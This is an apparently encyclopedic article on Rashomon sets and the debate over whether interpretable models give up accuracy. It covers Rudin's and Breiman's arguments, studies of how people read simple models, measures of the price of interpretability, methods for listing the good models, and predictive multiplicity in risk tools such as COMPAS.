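# Rashomon sets and the claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy

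## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best of them. For many problems the set is large, and its models differ widely in form. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and several colleagues argue that such a set usually contains a model that a person can understand, so requiring an understandable model means losing little or no accuracy. Many in the field believe the opposite. The question matters because courts, lenders and hospitals use predictive models, and a judge or doctor who cannot follow a model will struggle to catch its mistakes.

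### Manholes in New York

Rudin traces her view to work for Con Edison, New York City's power company. The company wanted to know which manholes were most likely to catch fire, explode or smoke, so that it could repair those first, but its records were poor. In *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (2012), Rudin, Waltz and colleagues report that dispatchers had typed "service box" in at least 38 ways on trouble tickets, and that a first attempt to match cables to manholes worked for only about half the cable records.

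Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that boosting gave no improvement over logistic regression. Boosting combines many small models, each of which concentrates on the errors of those before it, while logistic regression, a much older method, converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that the difference between algorithms on a fixed version of the grid data was no more than 1%.

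Another advantage of the simple model was that engineers could read it and object to errors. One possible error involved neutral cables, which carry no current. Manholes with a high share of them tended to have a record of serious events, but crews often added neutral cables when they repaired a manhole after such an event, and the cable records showed only the recent state of the network. A high share was therefore a sign of past trouble and not necessarily of future trouble, so the team ruled it out as an input. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that drew up a profile of each manhole to help experts judge the model's results.

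In a blind test on the Bronx, the team ranked 27,212 manholes without any data from 2009 and then compared the ranking with that year's events. The top tenth of the list contained 8 of the 18 manholes that had a serious event. A random ordering would have put about two there, so the ranking was useful, but the other 10 were further down the list.

Rudin draws two conclusions from the project, and the first has stronger support. A direct comparison showed that the methods performed equally well on a fixed dataset. The second conclusion, that readability then raised accuracy, rests on her experience of the work. In an interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she said that the corrected simple models did much better than the black boxes ever had. Clean data would presumably have helped a boosted model too, so the story is better evidence for the value of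 a model that experts can criticise than for a lasting lead in accuracy.

### Models, loss and two kinds of error

A model here is a rule that predicts an outcome from recorded facts about a case (the inputs). An analyst fits the model to training data, which are cases with known outcomes, and then tests it on test data, which are other cases with known outcomes that were not used in the fitting. The separate test matters because a flexible model can memorise its training cases and fail on new ones.

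Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest loss is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one, so the average loss is the error rate. A low error rate means little when the outcome is rare, since a model that never predicts a manhole fire is almost always right. Analysts then often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

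Most of the evidence for the claim concerns tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. Each column, such as age or income, is meaningful on its own, unlike a single pixel of a photograph.

A learning method does not consider every conceivable rule. It chooses from a hypothesis class, for example all logistic regressions on twenty inputs, or all decision trees (flowcharts of simple questions) with at most eight end points. Even the best conceivable rule makes some errors if the outcome varies in ways that the recorded inputs do not determine. This variation is outcome noise. The loss of a fitted model above that floor is its excess loss, and it has exactly two parts:

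excess loss = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the gap between the floor and the loss of the best model in the class, and it remains even with unlimited data. Estimation error is the gap between the loss of that best model and the loss of the model the method picks, and it arises because the method has only finite data to choose with. Let L be a model's average loss on new cases, L\* the floor, g the best model in the class and f the model picked. Then L(f) − L\* = [L(g) − L\*] + [L(f) − L(g)].

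Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off between approximation and estimation. Suppose that noise alone makes the best conceivable rule wrong in 25% of cases. The best small tree is wrong in 26%, and the small tree that a method picks using a thousand cases is wrong in 27%. A far larger class contains a rule that is wrong in only 25%, but with the same thousand cases the method picks one that is wrong in 27.5%. The small class loses one percentage point to approximation and one to estimation, while the large class loses two and a half points, all to estimation. The small tree is therefore more accurate, though with a million cases the result could easily reverse.

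### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

A black box is a model that people cannot understand, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are usually too complex. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it.

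An interpretable model is one whose form the designer has constrained so that a person can follow how it makes predictions without a second model to explain it. People disagree about how much a person must be able to follow, and which person.

A post hoc explanation is an approximate account of a black box's prediction, made after training and typically with a second, simpler model. Rudin objects that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any explanation needed alongside the black box must sometimes be wrong. An explanation can also match the black box's outputs while misrepresenting how it produces them. For example, age and criminal record correlate with race in the American data she has studied, so a second model could reproduce a risk score's outputs from race even if the score never uses race.

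### Breiman's effect and Breiman's dilemma

Both ideas in the argument come from *Statistical Modeling* (2001), an essay by the statistician Leo Breiman. He helped invent CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, and later developed random forests. The essay divides statisticians into two cultures. The first assumes a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear equation with random noise, and draws conclusions from the fitted coefficients. The second treats the process as unknown and looks for whatever rule predicts best on test data. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and sided with the second.

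Breiman's "Rashomon effect" was an argument against the first. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. With 30 candidate inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression. Breiman observed that many of these usually fit within 1% of the best, though they differ on which inputs matter. He could also get a quite different decision tree, with almost the same test error, by removing a random 2–3% of the training cases. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Anyone who infers nature's mechanism from one well-fitting model therefore has to explain why that model is more believable than others that fit about as well.

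The "Occam dilemma" was his name for a conflict between simplicity and accuracy. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. His main evidence compared single CART trees with random forests, in which many randomly varied trees vote on each case. Five of his ten data sets give the range of results:

| Data set | Test error, single tree | Test error, random forest |
|---|---|---|
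| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The gap between the tree and the forest varies by dataset, which matters for the later argument. On the diabetes data, the forest misclassified a quarter of the cases and the tree did only slightly worse. On letters and digits, where the right answer is seldom in doubt, the forest made well under half as many errors as the tree. The glass data, with only 214 samples, are an exception, because both the errors and the gap are large.

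Breiman advised people to fit the most accurate model first and extract information from it afterwards, rather than accept worse predictions for the sake of clarity. One way to extract it is to scramble one input and measure how much the error rises, which would now be called a post hoc explanation. He tried this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, where the error rate was 17.4% for logistic regression on 19 inputs and 12.3% for a random forest. With the scrambling test, he found that two nearly interchangeable inputs mattered most. Logistic regression on one of them alone had an error rate of 15.7%, closing a third of the gap with the forest. Breiman needed the forest to find that input, but the remaining difference amounts to about five patients.

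Bruce Hoadley, one of the essay's published commentators, had not encountered this dilemma in his work at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company. The company used scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic of a borrower. Hoadley reported that all the scorecards he fitted with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data, and that the smallest of them slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception. Hoadley's scorecard had 162 point values, so its simplicity is also open to question.

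### Rudin's answer to Breiman

In 2018 Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. As an example of this belief, she reproduced a chart by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls steadily as models become easier to explain. The chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also gave an early version of the Rashomon argument, which is that many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, and a large and varied set of such models probably includes a simple one. Her evidence that these sets are often large was indirect: very different algorithms often achieve similar accuracy on the same data.

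In her 2025 essay, Rudin argues that noise in the outcomes makes Breiman's Rashomon effect strong, and that where the effect is strong, his Occam dilemma disappears. She argues that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he compared random forests with the wrong simple models. A linear model can only represent risk as changing with age at a constant rate, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. CART builds a decision tree one question at a time, without checking whether a different tree of the same size would do better overall. Computers could hardly have managed more when CART was published in 1984, but current programs find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes these optimised trees and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per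 input.

This criticism of Breiman's evidence is fair, because a table of CART results cannot show how accurate the best small tree would have been. But only new measurements could show that the best small tree would have matched the forest.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form, (a), is that a trade-off is not inevitable. This is true if an interpretable model matches the best black box on even one task, and such tasks exist. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods on loan data that FICO, the credit-scoring company, released for a competition to explain black boxes. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8% and AUC from 0.757 to 0.806. An interpretable additive model scored highest on both, but each accuracy figure has a margin of two or three points, so most of the methods are tied.

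A stronger form, (b), is that the accuracy gap between the best interpretable model and the best black box is negligible for most noisy tabular problems. Rudin and her colleagues defend this version. It is a generalisation about many data sets, so single examples cannot prove it, and it depends on how small a gap must be to count as negligible. A sceptical blog post, Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), points out that a small rise in click rates can be worth billions of dollars to Google. The post also questions whether interpretable models can almost always keep up, because boosted trees and neural networks dominate open prediction competitions. Competition results are weaker evidence than they seem, since a competition rewards any lead, however slight.

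The strongest form, (c), is that the same holds for perception, language and design. Rudin does not assert this. She restricts (b) to noisy outcomes and treats vision and language as a different kind of problem, in which very complex neural networks dominate and the label is not left to chance. An image that contains a chair, for example, always contains a chair. She still thinks interpretable designs are possible for images, and in 2018 she described networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks they derive from. She told AIhub that researchers do not yet know what interpretability would mean for large language models.

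Rudin has used two distinctions to describe where (b) applies. In 2018 she separated data with meaningful columns from raw pixels and sound, and in 2025 she separated noisy outcomes from certain ones. These distinctions divide problems differently. Breiman's letters data form a table, with 16 measurements for each letter, but the outcome is nearly certain and the forest was much more accurate. Predicting from a mammogram whether a patient will develop cancer years later involves an image and a highly uncertain outcome. Rudin and colleagues accept that when a complicated function determines the labels without noise, the set of good models can be extremely small and may not include a simple one. Much of engineering design is like this, because a simulator usually returns the same score each time it tests the same design.

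## What makes a model interpretable, and how its price is measured

Researchers must decide which models count as interpretable before they can test whether such models lose much accuracy. The stricter the standard, the fewer models qualify, and the less accurate the best of them may be compared with a black box. Researchers have not agreed on a standard, and experiments with people only partly support the usual ones.

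### Three meanings of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from inputs to prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone could put into words, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The third property, algorithmic transparency, belongs to the training method rather than the finished model. Deep neural networks lack it, but linear regression has it because its fitting procedure provably reaches a single best solution.

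Four models show how far these properties can diverge, assuming that every input has a plain meaning:

| Model | Whole model | Work for one prediction | Meaning of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 5 leaves (end points) | 4 questions | At most 4 questions | Clear |
| Tree with 500 leaves | 499 questions | About 9 questions if balanced | Clear one at a time |
| Linear model with 2,000 inputs | 2,000 weights | 2,000 multiplications and a sum | Each weight depends on which other inputs are present |
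| GAM with 40 curves and 60 pair terms | 100 charts | 100 readings and a sum | Clear for curves, harder for pairs |

Only the five-leaf tree is easy in every respect. With the 500-leaf tree, a bank clerk could follow nine questions to explain one refusal, but could not keep all 499 questions in mind to check how the tree treats applicants in general. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the number of steps needed to make a single prediction. He concludes that linear models, rules and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep tree.

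The linear model does best on algorithmic transparency, provided that it has enough cases and no input duplicates others. Its weights are harder to interpret than they look, because each depends on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The questions in a decision tree are easy to understand, but Breiman got quite different trees when he removed a few per cent of the cases.

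### What slows readers down

Designers usually keep a model simulatable by limiting its size, so it matters which aspects of size make a model hard for people to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, timed people as they used decision sets, collections of independent if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing an input would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed a practice test and took no more than five minutes on any question.

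Extra concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules used as a unit, slowed people most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. An extra rule added about one second and an extra item in a rule's recommendation about two, though these effects were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating an input in more rules had no clear effect. The researchers were surprised that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination than when they used a name defined elsewhere.

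None of these kinds of complexity significantly changed how often people were right, perhaps because the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed. The largest model had only ten rules, and the practice test removed most of the people who struggled with logic, so the timings can't be extrapolated to a 500-leaf tree or to the general public. They do suggest that the number of leaves or weights is a crude measure of interpretability, since a short model with unfamiliar composite inputs may take longer to read than a longer one with plain inputs.

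### Whether clear models help people catch errors

A person who can work through a model may still not notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the main design, the model was a linear regression with two or eight inputs, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

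People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed that model's, even though most people would have done better by using the predictions unchanged.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who could not. The same happened in the second, which scaled prices down to typical American levels. In the third, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the researchers found no difference between the groups. The difference returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual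 combination of rooms. The weights probably distracted people from the apartment.

The participants were members of the public doing a short task with one type of model, and a doctor who uses the same score for years may behave differently. The study also contains evidence in favour of transparent models. The researchers could construct a misleading apartment because they could read the model's weights, just as Con Edison's engineers could object to an input because they could read the manhole model. Transparency may help people who inspect a model before its release more than those who consult it case by case.

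Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared types of model directly. They asked 168 people who worked in education about models that predict which Portuguese students will fail, and 168 who worked in property about models that predict which houses in King County, Washington, will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some saw the forest with SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

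People had to predict a model's output for one case and name the input that most affected its output overall. The researchers found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task, and people in both groups rated the interpretable models as more confusing. People had particular trouble with the housing tree. When asked for its most important input, 30 of 76 people chose the living area, 24 chose the area above ground and 20 chose the house's grade. Many simply chose the input used at the top of the tree or one near the bottom. By comparison, 71 of 84 people agreed on one answer for the linear regression, and 75 of 88 agreed on one for the forest with SHAP.

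These results do not show that people understood the forest, because everyone saw a ranking of the inputs by overall importance and could answer one of the two questions without understanding the model. Each person also answered only one question of each kind per model, which makes a real difference easy to miss. The answers about the tree still count against the assumption that untrained people can read a tree correctly.

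### The price of a constraint

Suppose that the people concerned have settled which models they can understand. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat the demand for such a model as a constraint on learning. Let H be the full hypothesis class and H′ the interpretable models in it. As before, L is the average loss on new cases, g is the best model in H and f is the model that the method picks. Let g′ and f′ be the corresponding models in H′. The price of the constraint is then

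L(g′) − L(g)

This price is never negative, because every model in H′ is also in H. But nobody can use g or g′, since finding them would take unlimited data. What a user pays is the difference between the two models that the method picks:

L(f′) − L(f) = [L(g′) − L(g)] + [estimation error in H′ − estimation error in H]

The last bracket is usually negative, because a smaller class leaves less room to choose badly. In the invented example from the previous section, the best small tree was wrong in 26% of cases and the best flexible model in 25%, so the price of the constraint is one percentage point. The price of the learned model varies with the amount of data:

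| Training cases | Error of learned small tree | Error of learned flexible model | Price of learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.0% | 27.5% | −0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 26.0% | 25.1% | +0.9 points |

Learning theory gives a reason to expect this pattern but does not guarantee it. If a method picks the model with the fewest training errors, its estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training and test error for any model in the class. With m training cases, that gap is very probably no more than a constant times √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. H′ cannot have a larger d than H, so its bound is no higher. But the bound covers the worst case, and as Dziugaite and colleagues point out, a learned model may do much better. A flexible method can therefore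 be more accurate even with modest data.

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) says that a trade-off arises only when the Rashomon set contains no interpretable model, meaning that requiring interpretability lowers accuracy by more than the tolerance. In the invented example, a small tree belongs to the Rashomon set if the tolerance is one point but not if it is half a point.

Requiring a model to be interpretable can also increase computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three lists of yes-or-no conditions, which answers yes if every condition on any one list holds. Such a rule is easy to read, but no fast method can reliably learn it in that form unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A fast method exists if the learner may express the same rule as one long list of three-part conditions. With 20 inputs, there are 64,000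 possible conditions for that list, so the result may be unreadable. The two forms make identical predictions, so the readable one is no less accurate but takes longer to find.

### A price without a dividing line

The constraint approach needs a yes-or-no verdict on every model. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, avoid this by scoring models on how easily someone could explain them step by step. For a linear model, a step sets or changes one weight. Each step produces an intermediate model with its own error, and the score adds these errors up:

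interpretability loss = γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … + γᴷ·c_K

Here c₁ is the error after the first step, K is the number of steps, and γ is a number the analyst chooses. A model's score is the lowest score among its sequences of steps, and lower is better. A large γ favours models with few steps, while a small γ favours sequences whose early steps are already accurate. Favouring few steps matches the common practice of counting weights or splits.

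The order in which a model's inputs are explained matters when the inputs are correlated. One example predicts a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, with both inputs standardized. Someone who explains height first has an intermediate error of 1.13. Someone who starts with weight has an intermediate error of 4.74, worse than the error of 2.04 with no model, because the weight term alone predicts that heavier children are younger, when they are older. Both finish with the same model and an error of 0.25.

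The price is a curve that shows the lowest error available at each level of interpretability. In an example using data on California schools, the first model predicted test scores from the share of pupils who qualified for subsidised lunches, and its error was 0.122. Four steps brought in district income, English learners and spending per pupil, and reduced the error to 0.097. The best linear model had an error of 0.095, but the difference of 0.002 doesn't measure the gap to a black box. The curve also changes with γ, so the analyst still has to judge what people find easy.

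The accuracy given up for interpretability also depends on the choice of loss. On the housing data of Bell and colleagues, the best black box classified 89% of houses correctly and the best interpretable model 88%. Because tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, the researchers also looked at the quarter that each model ranked highest. Gradient-boosted trees, which participants in the experiment never saw, did best, with expensive houses making up 85% of their picks, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model.

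That seven-point lead is probably overstated. About a quarter of all the houses were expensive, so a list of that length whose picks are 85% correct should contain about 85% of the expensive houses. The reported figure is 77%, against 74% for the best interpretable models, which suggests a lead of about three points.

### Whether the definition can stretch

Adding models to H′ never increases the accuracy lost by restricting the choice to H′, and the loss is zero when H′ includes every model. Defenders of interpretable models could therefore make the claim of little accuracy loss true by definition if they called each accurate model interpretable after learning its accuracy. Lipton made a related complaint in 2016 that claims about interpretability may have a "quasi-scientific character" because researchers make them without defining the term.

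Rudin holds that interpretability has no single definition and that the standard depends on the domain. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, quote her description of an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is "useful to someone, or obeys structural knowledge of the domain". This is why there is no universal limit on the number of leaves or curves. A nurse without a computer needs a score she can add up in her head, while a hospital's analysts could spend a week studying 100 charts.

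On its own, Rudin's definition excludes very little, since almost any model is useful to someone. It meets the objection only if people in the domain set the limit before they see which models are accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues must similarly assume in their analysis that whether a model counts as interpretable does not depend on the training data. Rudin's other test, that a simple model fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, is harder to apply loosely. A five-leaf tree and a GAM with six curves pass, but a GAM with 100 charts does not, even though a benchmark may list both GAMs under the same name.

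## How the Rashomon set is defined, measured and computed

The claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy depends on whether the Rashomon set contains a model that meets a given standard of interpretability. Checking this requires an exact definition of the set and a way to find its members.

### The set, its volume and its ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a hypothesis class F at tolerance θ as

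R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}

Here L̂ is a model's average loss on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest L̂, and θ is the tolerance, which the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong in 30% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong in at most 31%. Replacing L̂ with the loss on new cases gives the true Rashomon set. Users care more about that set, but nobody can observe it, so all measurements rely on a finite sample.

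The Rashomon volume is the size of the set. For a finite class it can be a simple count. For models with continuous weights it is the volume of the region that the good weights occupy, and an analyst may also count some models more heavily than others. The Rashomon ratio compares this volume with that of the whole class:

Rashomon ratio = volume of R(F, θ) / volume of F

The Rashomon ratio is the chance that a model drawn at random from F is good, and it can be tiny even when the set has many members. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four with 20 yes-or-no inputs. A set of a million such trees would have a ratio of about 10⁻¹³. They also cite measurements in which even large Rashomon sets, with a tolerance of five percentage points, made up only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of the class. Semenova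 and colleagues' proof that a large set contains a simple model under certain conditions therefore does not use "large" to mean a large share of all models.

### What the size depends on

The choice of class affects both measures. Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public datasets. In every case, the best model's training error first fell while the ratio grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell, which means that most of the models that the larger classes added were bad.

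The Rashomon set also depends on the measure used to define near-optimal performance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that models with small differences in loss can have large differences in AUC. The good models varied most on an apnea dataset when loss defined the set, and on a mammography dataset when AUC defined it.

Linear regression shows how the data and the measure of size come in. Let w be a model's weights, ŵ the best weights, and X the table of inputs with n rows. With squared error as the loss,

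L̂(w) − L̂(ŵ) = (w − ŵ)ᵀ (XᵀX/n) (w − ŵ)

The good weights therefore fill an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. The outcomes determine its centre but not its size, as Semenova and colleagues point out, so its volume is the same whether the outcomes are pure noise or follow a perfect straight line. Two nearly identical inputs stretch the ellipsoid, because shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the predictions. The ratio also depends on the range of weights the analyst allows, so doubling that range lowers the ratio even if it adds no good models.

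A Rashomon set differs from a flat minimum, a related idea in neural network research. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Flatness describes one connected region around one solution and requires weights that can vary continuously. A Rashomon set may consist of many separate regions, some of them steep, and also exists for decision trees, whose questions cannot be changed by tiny amounts.

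### Why 1,000 people may be too few to rank two models

Sampling error can justify a tolerance of one percentage point. Suppose the best model misclassifies 300 of 1,000 people, another misclassifies 310, and the two disagree on 100. Both are right or both are wrong on the other 900, so those people provide no evidence about which model is better. If the outcome is yes-or-no, exactly one model is correct for each of the 100, so the best model is correct for 55 and the other for 45, a difference that sampling error could produce.

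If the two models were equally accurate in general, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Over 100 tosses, the difference between the two models' error counts has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 people, or one percentage point of 1,000. For any two equally accurate models that disagree on a share d of n cases, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of √(d/n). The observed gap is only one standard error, and coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 37% of the time.

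The same gap would reach two standard errors with about 4,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose both models before seeing these people's data. If a program picked the best of millions of models using the same 1,000 people, its lead would be even weaker evidence that it is really better. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use.

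More data can break ties between models that come from sampling error. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, points out that other ties persist even with unlimited data, for example when nobody recorded a variable that matters. An analyst can also set the tolerance to reflect a preference. With data on a million people, an analyst could be sure that a readable model was one point worse than the best and still think it worth using.

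### Listing the good trees

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first program to list every member of the set for small decision trees. It scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and its tolerance is a percentage of the best score. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, and the best tree has four leaves and misclassifies 32% of cases. Its score is 0.36, so a tolerance of 10% admits trees with scores up to 0.396. Another four-leaf tree could then misclassify 35.6% of cases, 3.6 percentage points more than the best tree, and still qualify.

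The program first finds the best tree, which sets the threshold, and then builds other trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it adds up the errors in the finished leaves, the penalty for the leaves so far, and the errors that no tree could avoid because identical cases had different outcomes. If the total exceeds the threshold, every completion of that tree would too, so the program discards them all at once. It saves memory by grouping subtrees with the same score.

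The table shows results at a tolerance of 10%, or 15% for the votes. The number of trees is the running time multiplied by the reported number of trees per second.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no inputs | Running time | Good trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | 265,000 |
| FICO (loan default) | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | 81,000 |
| Monk2 (artificial puzzle) | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | 106 million |
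| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 15 | 3.5 minutes | 21,000 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |

These counts are very sensitive to the tolerance. On the FICO data, raising it from 10% to 15% increased the set from about 81,000 trees to about ten million. The set can also be very small, as on the votes data. Party membership is easy to predict from votes, so the best tree has a low score, and a tolerance set as a percentage of that score admits few other trees. Ordinary training methods find only a fraction of the set. In the same three seconds on COMPAS, a random forest produced about 200 of the set's members.

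TreeFARMS slows down sharply as the number of inputs grows. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, is much faster but may miss some good trees. For each question that could come next, it uses a quick method to complete the tree on both sides, and it drops the question if the completed tree exceeds the threshold, even though a better completion might have qualified. Every tree it returns is within the threshold.

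With a tolerance of 3% and a maximum depth of five, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds on a version of COMPAS with 44 inputs, while TreeFARMS took 65 seconds. On customer data with 472 inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and an exact program called SORTeD took 34 hours. TreeFARMS did not finish within the limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. On 11 million simulated particle collisions, only PRAXIS finished, in 40 minutes.

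PRAXIS recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the Rashomon set, on average, on the 22 datasets for which the researchers had the complete set. Its recovery rate on the largest problems is unknown, because no program can compute the complete set for comparison. The gain in speed still matters for accuracy, because Xin and colleagues had to reduce each dataset to between 10 and 32 yes-or-no inputs, which discards information that a better tree might have used.

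### Additive models and mixtures of model types

Generalized additive models (GAMs) have continuous weights, so nobody can list every good model. Heile and colleagues describe a method, published by Zhong and colleagues in 2023, that approximates the Rashomon set. It samples weights from a smooth region centred on the best weights, much like the ellipsoid for linear regression.

A Rashomon set of trees has a more basic limitation as evidence for the claim, because it compares trees only with the best tree. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) instead compared each model with the best model of any type. They drew 8,000 settings for each of six training methods, which included boosted trees, neural networks, linear models, CART and optimal sparse trees. A model was included in the set if its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome,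 was within 5% of the best.

Training and testing all 48,000 candidates is slow, so the algorithm trains a few, predicts the scores of the rest, and next trains whichever candidate would most reduce the uncertainty about which ones belong to the Rashomon set. On average, it identified the set's members more accurately than the comparison methods.

Interpretable models had mixed results. On COMPAS, all six methods produced qualifying models, including 33 CART trees, though boosted trees (178) and neural networks (66) were more common. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, no optimal sparse tree qualified. TreeFARMS had found about 21,000 good trees for the car data, so a set can contain thousands of trees even when none matches the best model of another type. Another kind of interpretable model might still have qualified. The Brier score may also disadvantage small trees, because they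 give every case in a leaf the same probability.

### How training affects the measured size

For neural networks, researchers often train the same design many times and count how many of the resulting networks perform nearly as well as the best one. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found that this count depends on what varies between runs. They trained groups of 100 networks on five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training cases, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

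On three datasets (speech measurements, handwritten digits and waveforms), varying the order of the cases usually gave the largest sets, and varying the starting weights gave the smallest. Different starting weights spread the accuracies more widely, so fewer networks came close to the best one. On the speech data, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points when the starting weights varied and 1.2 points when the order did. Yet networks with different starting weights often disagreed more about individual cases. The number of networks close to the best one therefore depends partly on the training procedure and is a poor guide to how much the good models differ.

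The choice of software can have a similar effect. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) ran AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that automatically train many types of model, on 28 datasets. H2O produced smaller sets than AutoGluon, but the models in H2O's sets disagreed more. Some of the difference in size may be due to the researchers limiting H2O to 20 models to avoid running out of memory.

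### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Marx and colleagues measure it in two ways, both relative to the model in use. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if a single other model from the set replaced the one in use.

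Discrepancy can't exceed twice the current model's error rate plus the tolerance, because whenever two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them is wrong. With an error rate of 30% and a tolerance of one point, the limit is 61%. Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for linear models on the COMPAS data. One model that was 1% less accurate than the best model gave different predictions for over 17% of people, and the predictions for 44% depended on which model was chosen.

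In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement in their study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built possible replacements that add up whole-number points for each risk factor. They found 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. For 1,881 people released in 2019, two of these models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions, even though their point values differed considerably. By their formula, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people could agree as little as 54% of the time.

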